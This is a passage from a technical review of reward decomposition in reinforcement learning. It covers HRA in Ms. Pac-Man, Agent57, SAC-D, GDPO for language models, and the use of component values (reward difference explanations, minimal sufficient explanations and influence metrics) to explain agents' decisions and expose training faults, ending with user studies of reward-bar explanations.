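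A neural network has to find a compact approximation that fits all these combinations, rather than storing them one by one. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that the optimal value function sometimes has no good compact approximation, which makes learning slow and unstable. They propose having the network learn a different function, such as the sum of separately learned component values. This function can be far from the optimal values and still lead to good behaviour, because an agent uses its values only to rank the available actions. A reward can be divided in infinitely many ways, so they recommend one in which each component depends on only a few features of the state.

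### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

In the fruit task, HRA's network takes 110 binary inputs, 100 for the agent's position and ten for the fruits. These feed a hidden layer of 250 units, followed by ten *heads*, one per fruit location. Each head outputs an estimate for each of the four possible moves. An *aggregator* adds up the ten estimates for each move, and the agent takes the move with the highest total. All the heads learn at the same time from the same experience, but each uses only its own reward component.

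Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with a DQN that used an identical network. The DQN trains the network so that the heads' total matches the overall reward, while HRA trains each head to match its own reward component. Both methods learned from data generated by a randomly moving agent, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and discount factor separately for each. HRA learning the random policy's values clearly outperformed the best DQN, which learned the optimal values. The DQN did worse when it learned the random policy's values, so HRA would still have done better if both had used the same target.

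A designer can also build knowledge of the task into each head. Van Seijen and colleagues first removed irrelevant inputs, so that each head received only the agent's position and information about its own fruit. This improved HRA, but the DQN did worse with the same reduced network. They then fixed each head's value at zero once its fruit was gone. Each head only had to learn the value of each position while the fruit was there, so a simple table could replace the hidden layer, and performance improved sharply. In the last version, each head learned to predict the agent's arrival at its assigned location, whether or not a fruit was there. It output this prediction when a fruit was present and zero otherwise. The agent therefore learned about all ten locations in every episode, including the five that were empty.

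### Ms. Pac-Man

The Atari game Ms. Pac-Man is a much larger problem. The player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life on contact with any of four ghosts. Eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points.

Van Seijen and colleagues extracted object positions from the screen and gave them to the agent as eleven grids: one each for Ms. Pac-Man, the four ghosts, the four blue ghosts, the bonus fruit and the pellets. These grids can form about 10⁷⁷ different inputs. Instead of a value for each input, HRA learns close to 1,800 *location predictors*, each for one spot in one of the game's four mazes. A predictor uses Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction to estimate how readily she would reach that spot by moving at random. It has about 1,000 states, few enough to store its values in a table.

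To value an object, the agent looks up the predictor for the object's current location and multiplies its output by a weight. The weights are 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. The pellet weights match the game's points. The weights for fruits and blue ghosts are rough substitutes for points that vary during the game, from 100 to 5,000 for a fruit. The researchers added the ghost penalty as a shaping reward and chose its size to balance scoring against survival. The agent ignores where a ghost is heading because it uses only the ghost's current location.

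The table compares the scores with those of A3C, a deep learning method from 2016 that learns a single value function. With a fixed start, every game begins the same way. With a random start, the agent takes over at a random point in a game a human has been playing.

| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
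| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA reached these scores after about 150 million frames of play, while A3C trained for 800 million.

Van Seijen and colleagues also reported a score of 999,990, the maximum possible, because the counter returns to zero at a million. The agent reached it in fewer than 3,000 episodes with the help of an added memory. Whenever the agent cleared a level without losing a life, it stored the sequence of actions. When it met the same level again, an extra head gave the stored action a value high enough to override all the others. The game is deterministic, so from a fixed start the same actions have the same results. The memory helps only in situations it has recorded, so the score of 23,770 from random starts is a better measure of what HRA learned.

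### When the ghosts outweighed the last pellets

The first version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent did badly because it kept repeating the same poor route. Van Seijen and colleagues added a head that outputs random values for the first 50 steps, so that every game unfolded differently. The score then rose to about 10,000 points before starting to fall. The agent had trouble finishing levels because, when only a few pellets remained, their combined value was too small to outweigh the ghosts. Further training made this worse, because the agent avoided the ghosts more strongly as its predictors improved.

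Suppose a move towards the last pellet raises the pellet's predictor by 0.05 and a distant ghost's predictor by 0.01. With weights of 10 and −1,000, the move gains 0.5 on the pellet and loses 10 on the ghost, so the agent avoids the move. Early in a level, the combined gain from dozens of pellets can make up for such a loss.

Van Seijen and colleagues solved the problem by normalising the total value of all the point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. The pellets' influence then no longer faded as the level emptied, and the score kept rising. However, the composite value was no longer a fixed weighted sum of the component values, because each pellet's contribution now depended on how many others were left. The additivity theorem therefore no longer applied to the agent.

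### How much of the score is due to the split?

Clean inputs alone do not explain HRA's success. When A3C received object positions instead of pixels, it scored only about 250 points more from a fixed start and slightly less from a random one. But A3C also lacked HRA's location predictors, hand-set object weights and extra exploration heads, and HRA performed very poorly without any exploration heads. The comparison therefore does not show how much of HRA's advantage came from splitting the reward.

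HRA also hardly used the game's points to learn. It learned to predict its own arrival at places in the maze, and the researchers supplied the formula that turns those predictions into values. That formula needs a reward that splits by object, so the effects of the split and of the designers' knowledge can't be fully separated. The above-human scores in Ms. Pac-Man are probably due at least as much to that knowledge as to the split. The fruit task is a better test of decomposition because both methods had the same network and inputs. Decomposition clearly helped there, but the reward in that task divides neatly by location.

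Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57* (2020) that a later DeepMind agent beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Ms. Pac-Man. They designed the agent to make as few assumptions as possible about each game.

### Separate networks for points and exploration

Agent57 also splits its reward, but into only two components: the game's points and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Two networks with the same structure each learn one component value, and the agent acts on

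$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{points}}(s,a)+\beta\,Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a)$$

where β sets how much exploration counts. The agent learns 32 policies with different values of β and different discount factors. For each policy, both networks use the overall-greedy target.

The argument about simpler inputs doesn't apply here, since each network receives all the inputs that a single one would. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that, under a simple form of gradient descent, learning the two values separately is equivalent to learning their sum. In practice, they say, using two networks helps because each can adapt to the scale and variability of its own reward. Points can be rare, while the bonus typically arrives much more often, and an earlier agent that learned one value for the mixture was sometimes unstable even in simple environments. They found that the split made training considerably more stable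 over a large range of bonus sizes. The split was one of several improvements in Agent57, which also learns which of its policies to use and trains on longer stretches of experience.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, gives a related reason for using two networks. Each prediction error produces a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. If two components share a network, their gradients can interfere, especially when the bonus draws the agent away from the game's real goal.

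### What splitting costs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested reward decomposition with components that share both the network and the full state. They hoped only that the agent would learn no worse than without decomposition, since they wanted the component values for diagnosing faults. Their template, with one output per reward component, works with many *actor-critic* algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. It lets reward decomposition handle continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint.

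They applied this template to soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared the result with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots. In theory, the outputs should sum to the value that SAC learns, but the unmodified template, which they call SAC-D-Naive, did significantly worse than SAC and needed two corrections.

One correction takes all the component values from whichever of SAC's two value networks has the lower total, which turns the naive version into SAC-D. The other, Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), deals with conflicting gradients. At each step, it reweights the components' gradients to maximise the improvement of the component that would improve least. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, CAGrad tended to give less weight to the components with the largest errors, which stopped them from dominating the shared network.

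The second correction mattered most for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With only the first correction, SAC-D did worse on Ant than any other version. Even an untrained Ant seldom ends an episode by failing, so the critic has few examples of failure to learn from and predicts it badly. Failure cuts off both the reward for moving forward and the penalty for effort, so a bad prediction causes errors in the values of both. These errors partly cancel in a single value but not in separate ones, which is probably why SAC did better. When MacGlashan and colleagues changed the task so that episodes never ended in failure, both algorithms improved and the gap between them shrank considerably.

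With both corrections, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. It had a clear lead on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, and kept that lead when the researchers repeated the comparison with a fixed ratio of training steps to experience. They suggest that learning several predictions may help the network form more useful internal features, but make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain. The second correction, CAGrad, slows training. On the obstacle course, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D with the first correction completed 142, and SAC-D with both completed 26. SAC-D with both corrections may therefore take longer to train even when it learns more from each step.

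### Learning from several weightings

Extra predictions can improve learning even without a separate value for each component. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes an agent that stores the reward components of its past steps and recombines them with new weights, between a quarter and four times the original ones. The network receives the weights as an input and learns to act well under each set. About half the updates still use the original weights, and the agent always follows the original reward when it gathers experience.

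On 23 simulated control tasks, this training improved performance on the original reward by about 10%. Performance improved significantly with a critic of 2.5 million parameters but did not improve with one of 0.3 million, which fits the finding that component values make the prediction problem harder.

Nauman and colleagues also tried adding rewards from related tasks, such as standing or walking for an agent that has to run. A separate head for each reward worked about as well as telling the network which reward applied. Rewards tended to help more when their gradients conflicted more often with those of the original reward (a correlation of 0.51 across 48 pairs of tasks and rewards). Conflict between gradients is therefore not always a reason to keep two rewards apart, though the correlation doesn't show that the conflict caused the improvement.

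### Robots with changing weights and several goals

If an agent has separate component values, its designer can change their weights during training. MacGlashan and colleagues did this by hand on the obstacle course. They gradually raised the penalty for falling, and the robot made faster progress early on. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to change the weights in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*.

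The AHRS system extends Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm, with one branch of the value network per reward component. Before training, a language model writes a set of rules for calculating the components' weights from the mean and variance of each component's returns. One rule, for example, gives more weight to components that are improving quickly. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o picks a rule based on the robot's performance on each component. The language model also writes one additional reward component to help the robot learn.

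On six simulated robots, AHRS collected 6.48% more reward on average than PPO trained on the plain sum. Without the additional reward component, the average gain was about 4.3%. The results depended heavily on how the weights were set. The robots did worse than with plain PPO on three of the six tasks when Huang and colleagues picked the rules at random, on three when the language model set the weights directly, and on two when the weights followed a fixed rule from earlier work.

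These experiments don't isolate the effect of separate values, because none of them uses separate branches with constant weights. In theory, that effect should be small. PPO improves a policy using the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. With accurate values and constant weights, the components' advantages add up to the ordinary advantage, so the policy update would be the same. Most of the gain probably comes from the changing weights and the additional reward.

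*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* offers a closer comparison between split and single values. Its method learns a separate value for each intermediate goal, while a rival method gives similar rewards for progress but learns a single value. On five navigation and walking tasks, each with 30 training runs, the separate-value method had the best average success rate. The single-value rival did slightly better on two walking tasks but worse on a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze. Both methods used a hand-written planner during training.

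Splitting the reward by goal helps in this setting because plans vary in length, while a network that estimates the value of one goal at a time always has the same number of inputs. The network can also learn about an intermediate goal from any earlier attempt that happened to reach it. However, training takes more computation as the number of goals grows.

### Agents with several needs

Animals have to balance needs, such as food and water, whose urgency keeps changing. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) compares two kinds of simulated agent that must keep several bodily variables stable. One kind has a subagent for each need, and the other learns from a single combined measure of success. The agents with subagents met their needs better, explored without an added exploration rule, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number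 of conflicting needs grew. The paper traces the last two advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient representations, which supports the original argument that separate values are simpler to learn.

Adding up several values can help even if none of them corresponds to a reward component. In *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) built a critic that learns its own set of functions and adds them together, with weights that depend on the goal. The same weights combine a set of simple behaviours into a policy. On one simulated robot, their single-layer network learned faster than a standard network with two layers. So if an agent that splits the reward outperforms a standard agent, that does not by itself show that the designer's reward components were the right parts to learn.

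### Language models with several rewards

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answering correctly, using the right format and staying within a length limit. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no value network. For each question, the model generates a group of responses. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average total reward from the response's total reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

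Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this calculation can erase differences between rewards. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, twice the advantages in the first. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

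GDPO compares finished responses instead of predicting future rewards, so it has no component values. It addresses the problem seen with ghosts and pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, where one part of a sum outweighed another. But GDPO can still miss differences between responses with equal totals, such as when two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. If the two rewards are equally weighted, each response's normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out, so GDPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues use this example but overlook the cancellation, and say that GDPO would preserve the difference.

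In the GDPO experiments, separate normalisation helped most with secondary requirements such as format and length. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With GDPO, average accuracy was 32.8% and the model used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO keeps some of the differences it otherwise loses, but the model then never learned the format.

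Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve mathematics problems correctly within 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training it scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were over the limit. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. In a coding task with three rewards, code from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer over-long responses.

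Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information before answering. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, with another model scoring each image on several criteria.

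## How do component values explain a decision or expose a fault?

The delivery robot prefers the long route because it loses only 0.9 on delivery and gains 1.1 on travel. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such a list of differences, here −0.9 and +1.1, a *reward difference explanation* (RDX). For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the entry for component i is

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2)=w_i\left[Q_i(s,a_1)-Q_i(s,a_2)\right]$$

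A positive entry in the RDX favors a₁, and a negative entry favors a₂. The entries add up to the difference between the two composite values, so together they account for the agent's whole preference. Any value the two actions share cancels out. For example, the robot expects a delivery reward of more than 8 on either route, but the delivery entry is only −0.9.

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface in which the user steps through a recorded episode, stops at a decision and picks two actions to compare. It then shows the reward difference explanation (RDX) for those actions as a bar chart. The bars reflect the agent's actual expected returns only if every component value is estimated for the policy the agent will follow, as it is with the overall-greedy target.

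Reward decomposition has become the usual way to explain an action by its rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds ten that explain single actions by their rewards, eight of which use reward decomposition. One of these eight compares two speeds for a robot that works alongside a person, with a bar for each of four reward components.

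### The fewest reasons that settle a choice

An RDX with ten or more bars is hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps only the most important reasons for and against the preferred action. Suppose an agent prefers a₁ to a₂ and the differences in their component values are +4, +3, +1, −5 and −1, for a total of +2.

The calculation starts with the disadvantage d, the combined size of all the negative differences. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences that outweighs d:

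$$d=\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\;\;\text{such that}\;\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i>d$$

Here d is 5 + 1 = 6. The largest positive difference, 4, is less than d, but 4 + 3 = 7 exceeds it, so MSX⁺ is {4, 3}. Adding positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d always finds such a set.

The negative part shows why all of those reasons are necessary. If someone dropped the smallest reason in MSX⁺, the remaining advantage would be v. The negative part is the smallest set of negative differences that outweighs v:

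$$v=\sum_{i\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i,\qquad \text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\;\;\text{such that}\;\sum_{i\in M}(-\Delta_i)>v$$

In the example, v is 7 − 3 = 4. The difference of −5 outweighs this on its own, so MSX⁻ is {5}. The explanation is that the differences of +4 and +3 favor a₁ and the difference of −5 counts against it. It omits the differences of +1 and −1.

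An MSX doesn't show how close the decision was. If the last difference were −1.9 instead of −1, the MSX would be the same, but the agent's margin would fall from 2 to 1.1. Nor does it always save space. The robot's MSX contains both of its components. If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, to show that a₁ is better in every respect. (Their formula, read strictly, would still keep one positive reason, since an empty sum is not greater than zero.)

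Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a similar idea for planning problems in 2009. They didn't show the user any negative reasons, and they assumed the worst possible value for every reason they left out, which makes explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's predicted values, since its preference depends on them.

### Measuring influence when actions are continuous

A reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two particular actions. A robot that can push a joint with any amount of force has infinitely many alternatives, and it isn't obvious which one to compare with the action it chose. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's *influence*, which is how much the agent's action would change if the designer removed that component.

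Ideally, they would find the best policy with the component and the best policy without it, and measure the distance between the two actions in a given state. That would mean retraining the agent for every component. So they keep the current component values and compare a single small improvement to the action. The improvement moves the current action ā uphill on the composite value, by a step size λ times the slope (the gradient, if the action has several dimensions). With Q₋ᵢ for the composite value without component i, the influence is

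$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{-i}(s,\bar a)\bigr\|$$

The formula becomes simpler because the component values add up. Removing component i subtracts wᵢQᵢ from the composite value and leaves the rest as it was, so all the other components cancel:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\bigl\|\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\bigr\|$$

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its weighted value changes with the action, measured at the chosen action. A component can contribute a large value and still have almost no influence if its value is about the same whatever the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues usually divide each influence by the sum of all of them to get a *fractional influence*, which does not depend on λ.

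Two components that have opposite effects on an action can both have a high fractional influence. Suppose that as a walking robot pushes harder, its value for forward progress changes with a slope of 5, its value for effort with a slope of −5, and its value for a steady head with a slope of 1. The fractional influences are 45%, 45% and 9%. Removing either of the large components would change the action a lot, but removing both would leave it unchanged because the net slope would still be 1.

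Such opposition is normal in a well-trained agent, because the weighted slopes add up to zero at an action that maximises the composite value, unless that action is at the limit of its range. If the reward had only two components, their weighted slopes would be equal and opposite, so each would have a fractional influence of exactly 50%, however steep the slopes were. The metric is more informative when there are several components and when a designer tracks it over time.

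MacGlashan and colleagues compare the influence of reward components during one run of the obstacle course Bipedal Walker Hardcore. Forward progress has more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot is about to fall into a pit and from the moment it gets stuck onward. They conclude that an agent that can't advance chooses standing over falling, and that more exploration might help if there is a way past the obstacle.

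### What the bars revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used their interface to examine agents for Lunar Lander. In their version, the agent can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. A safe landing gives a reward of 100 and a crash gives −100. The smaller terms for angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed are shaping rewards, added only to guide learning. The agents with the overall-greedy and on-policy targets learned to land consistently, while the policy of the local-greedy agent, HRA, kept getting worse.

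Even in the successful agents, the shaping rewards determined almost every decision. Close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the speed and distance rewards. The landing and crash rewards had little influence there or on most other decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a different algorithm and continuous actions. Averaged over ten training runs, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout. The researchers interpreted this as a possible sign that the agents relied too much on shaping rewards.

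However, the bars for landing and crashing are small partly because of how an RDX works. Each component value measures the return expected if the agent takes an action and then follows its usual policy. A skilled lander that misses one burst of the engine can fire it a moment later and still land safely, so firing now and waiting differ little in their chance of a crash. The bars show that shaping rewards settle the individual choices, but not whether an agent trained with weaker shaping rewards would land differently. A designer could find that out only by training such an agent.

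HRA crashed by toppling over or flying out of the frame. Just before one crash, its RDX showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent was ending the episode early to escape further penalties, and they attribute this to HRA's local-greedy target.

The interface also exposed a numerical fault in HRA, which had learned large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, whose adaptive step sizes can produce small positive estimates early in training. The learning rule then uses those estimates as targets for others, so the error can grow. The local-greedy target probably makes this worse, because it always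 takes the highest estimate for the next state. The sign of a composite value would not have revealed the fault, because a composite value can be positive or negative.

This also limits how much readers can trust the explanation of the crash. The RDX correctly showed how HRA ranked its two actions, but HRA based that ranking partly on impossible values.

### Three repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues also used component values to repair training problems. The repairs demonstrate the method but weren't necessary, since the agents eventually learned good policies for both environments without them.

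One problem was that the lander's observations lacked information needed to predict the landing reward. MacGlashan and colleagues took an agent that already landed well and compared each component's predicted value with the discounted reward that followed. Most predictions matched, but the landing value stayed flat at the end of the episode when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth 78 when it is 25 steps away and 99 when it is one step away, but a network that receives the same input at both moments must predict the same value.

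MacGlashan and colleagues trained two new predictors of the landing reward on 2,000 recorded episodes, one with an extra input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving and one without it. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.52 to almost 1. The test did not measure whether the agent landed any better.

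The second repair dealt with impossible signs. After the agent had learned to land, its value for the crash penalty drifted back and forth across zero. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the learning target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\bigl(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\bigr)$$

They also penalized any positive prediction during training. This kept the crash values negative and made them easier to interpret, but the agent performed no better. The fault was most visible when they cut the agent's store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, and their published comparison uses that harder setting.

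The third repair, gradually raising the penalty for falling on the obstacle course, did improve behaviour. A robot that moves at random there falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than forward progress. The predicted value of forward progress was close to zero, meaning that the robot was not moving forward and did not predict that it would. MacGlashan and colleagues inferred that the penalty for falling was suppressing exploration. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than robots trained with a constant weight.

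The paper describes the weight as nearing 1 after a million training steps, but with the formula and constants in its appendix, the weight would pass 0.95 within about 5,000 steps, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the schedule.

In each case, the component values narrowed down where to look, but the designers also had to draw on their own knowledge of the task. They had to know that the simulator delays the landing reward, that a crash can never be good, and that a random walker mostly falls. The method also works best with algorithms that choose actions by their Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that component values are less closely tied to an algorithm's behavior if it improves its policy directly from the rewards it has collected.

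### Splitting the explanation by time

A component value adds up rewards from different moments, so an RDX can't show whether an action brings less of something or only brings it later. For the robot, splitting the RDX by step as well as by component removes the ambiguity:

| Long route minus short route | Delivery | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | −1 + 3 = +2 | +2 |
| Second step | 0 − 9 = −9 | −0.9 | −9.9 |
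| Third step | +8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Sum | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

The delivery column shows a delayed parcel rather than a lost one. If the long route took no longer but had a 10% risk of losing the parcel, the delivery entry in the ordinary RDX would also be −0.9.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) show in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* how an agent can learn such a table. They train one value function for the next step, one for the next two steps, and so on. Subtracting each value from the one after it and undoing the discount gives the amount expected at a single step. The method can also predict the probability of an event at each step. If each event carries a fixed reward, multiplying that reward by the event's probability gives the event's contribution to the expected reward.

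Ruggeri and colleagues run their test on a simulated taxi that gains 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Traffic blocks one move in ten, and a blocked move still uses fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi drives straight to the passenger. The prediction shows it finishing around step 10, with a possible penalty for running out of fuel at about the same point. With 9 units, it refuels first, and the predicted drop-off is between steps 23 and 29. The researchers suggest that a designer who finds the first plan too risky could raise the penalty for running out of fuel.

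They checked the predictions against exact probabilities, found mean squared errors of at most about 0.0006, and concluded that the explanations are trustworthy. But for actions that the taxi would not choose, the largest error in the probability of a move averaged 0.78 over ten runs. Every contrast with a rejected action depends on such predictions, so a single explanation can be badly wrong even when the average error is very small.

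Towers and colleagues apply the same idea to larger problems, but without reward components. They retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of their next 40 rewards separately. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between the predictions for "fire" and "do nothing" showed one upward and one downward spike, then stayed at zero, because firing was predicted to bring the same reward slightly earlier. They call combining this method with reward components a clear next step.

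### Finding out why the agent expects a reward

It may be unclear what in a situation led an agent to give a component a high value. A common way to investigate this is with a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Towers and colleagues made separate maps for near and distant rewards in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The ball mattered most for the next reward, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.

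*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tests saliency maps on individual component values, with less encouraging results. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer scores by hitting a gopher and by filling in its holes. The map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because the farmer fills a hole and is therefore an effect of the reward, not its cause. The network may have been using the scoreboard, since the score is a clue to what has just happened, but the map doesn't show a user why filling a hole earns points.

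To address this, the researchers train a mask for each reward component that hides part of the agent's input. Training pushes each mask to keep enough of the input to predict the component's immediate reward, to hide as much as possible, and to overlap little with the other masks. The researchers also train the network to ignore features they know are irrelevant, such as the scoreboard. The resulting masks picked out the farmer and the gopher much more precisely.

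These clearer pictures omit information that the agent uses. The agent chose the same action from the masked input as from the full input 85% of the time in Gopher, but only 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. When the masks weren't trained to hide information or avoid overlap, agreement in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%, but the masks hid very little. The masks also show what predicts the next reward, while a component value covers all future rewards. When the researchers tied the masks to the component values, the masks in Gopher were less distinct and picked up irrelevant objects again, although this version worked better in a small grid world.

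Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that reward-based explanations need a further step before anyone can act on them. They propose tracing which training experiences shaped each component value, so that a designer would know which experiences to remove to change that value. Methods already exist for such tracing with a single overall value.

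### Checking expectations against outcomes

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are the agent's estimates and may be wrong. They could check the landing value by comparing the prediction with the result, because the agent did land. An RDX also depends on the value of an action the agent rejected, which has no result to compare.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which uses a simulator to compare the agent's chosen action with its second-best one. COViz forces the agent to take the second-best action once, then lets it follow its own policy. In the paper, agents drive on a simulated motorway and earn rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The display shows where the car would be seven steps after each action, and can include the component values. A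 user can then check whether the car goes faster after the action with the higher component value for speed. However, seven steps show only short-term consequences, and each display shows a single outcome, whereas a component value is an average over all possible outcomes.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to get the reward components without retraining the agent. The system uses GPT-4.1, a language model, to answer questions about an agent that controls the water levels in a set of connected tanks. GPT-4.1 rewrites the code that calculates the reward so that it returns each component separately. The system then simulates what follows an action, records each component at each step, and describes the resulting charts in words. These charts depend on how GPT-4.1 divides the reward. The system chose the right type of explanation for 96.7% of users' questions.

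This makes reward decomposition available for agents that never learned component values. However, the simulated totals show what would happen after an action, if the simulator is accurate, but not what the agent expected when it chose. With a lander like the HRA one, the simulation would reveal the coming crash, but the designer couldn't tell that the agent had assigned a positive value to a penalty.

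## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

The researchers who found faults in Lunar Lander agents had built or trained those agents themselves. Other researchers have tested whether component values also help people who know little about AI. They usually present the values as *reward bars*, a chart with one bar per reward component for an action.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank and must attack one of four surrounding objects, such as enemy forts and friendly towns, each turn. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. The reward has six components: one for damage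 and one for destruction in each of three categories (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars for all four possible attacks, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

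### Describing how the agent decides

The researchers scored each description against four points, worth 25% each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The agent's designers wanted it to follow these principles, according to *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment. Participants could also earn small bonuses for subtler observations and lose marks for errors.

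People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 studies). The 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than the 62 who did not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .086). But neither explanation alone did significantly better than no explanation, so the experiment doesn't establish that reward bars help on their own.

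Some of the benefit may also come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly tells them one of the four points, that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the people who saw bars, 36 made this point, compared with 10 of the others. This accounts for about 10 percentage points of the difference in participants' average score, which the published statistics imply is roughly 14 in total.

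### Predicting the next action

No group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions. Participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. Four decisions were easy enough that at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted them correctly. On some others, every group did worse than random guessing among the four objects.

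One case participants found hard was the agent attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At one such decision, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants overlooked the tank's own health, which the saliency maps might have helped them notice.

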